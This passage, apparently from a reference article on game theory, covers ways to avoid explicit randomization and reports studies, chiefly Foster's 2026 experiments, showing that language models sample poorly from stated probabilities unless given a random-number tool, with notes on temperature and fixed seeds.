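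There are several ways to avoid randomizing. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert to recommend an action and paying them a share of the profit. The recommendation doesn't reveal what the other actions would have done, and the decision maker must be able to value each outcome. Hudson has two or more experts compete, and pays each the difference between their own accuracy and the average accuracy of the others. An expert then gains nothing by steering the company toward solar if a rival's forecast for solar is equally accurate. The company considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, so one expert can't hide a good action by giving it an unfavourable forecast. In every equilibrium, the company takes the best action without randomizing. This result assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, and the payments give them a strict incentive to be accurate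 only about the action taken.

Uncertainty about other people can also replace explicit randomization, as in Harsanyi's theorem. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a system in which people report their beliefs simultaneously. Nobody knows what the others will report, so each person thinks any decision is possible, even though the rule that turns reports into decisions is deterministic. Under some technical conditions, reporting honestly is then strictly best.

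### Language models as randomizers

A language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, but those probabilities need not match the ones the task requires for mixing.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster (2026) tested six models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, he asked the models to choose a named letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and otherwise choose a second letter. Each request began a new conversation, and he varied the letters and their order. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. When the stated probability was 50%, Gemini chose the named letter 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when that letter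 came first and 67% when it came second.

Showing the models their past choices produced more balanced totals but not independent draws. When Foster asked for even odds, Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so the first nine choices always determined the tenth. With a fair coin, only about 12 of the 48 sequences would split evenly.

Giving the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 cut their average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Exact sampling would produce about the same error with that many replies.

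Foster also had the models play Matching Pennies with unequal prizes. In equilibrium, a player whose prize for one kind of match is raised still chooses each action half the time. But when that prize was at its largest and the models had no tool, they chose the action with that prize in at least 95% of replies. In an experiment published in 2001, 96% of human players did the same.

The indifference problem appears in the models' written reasoning. In all 48 replies that Foster sampled from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku (for Haiku, only as the second player), the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also found that models could derive the right strategy but did not carry it out.

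The random-number tool helped only if a model used it. Gemma drew a number in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7% when they were not. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a model's past choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no significant gain against Haiku or Luna.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* also found that models struggled to sample from probability distributions. It tested 11 models on 15 distributions, both by requesting many samples in one response and by requesting each sample separately.

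*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) excluded external software to measure what the models could do alone. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models play games such as rock-paper-scissors against a deterministic opponent that could query the model. It found that models were less predictable before the additional training that makes them follow instructions.

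A setting called temperature controls how random a model's text is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer, and anyone with a copy of the model and the prompt can predict it. Higher temperatures make the options closer to equally likely, which helps only when they should be equally likely. Foster could adjust the temperature of three models, and no setting he tried made them match the stated probabilities.

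Software that generates random numbers can fail in a similar way. It usually computes them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that code often specifies a fixed seed. If a model writes and runs such code afresh for each decision, it gets the same "random" number every time. Asking the model to choose a new seed brings back the original problem, because the model must pick the seed at random, and models pick some numbers, such as 42, more often than others.

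A fixed seed makes identical copies of an agent draw the same numbers. This would help two copies that have to choose the same side of a coin to beat an opponent, as long as the opponent doesn't know the seed. But it would break any guarantee that relies on the copies making independent draws.
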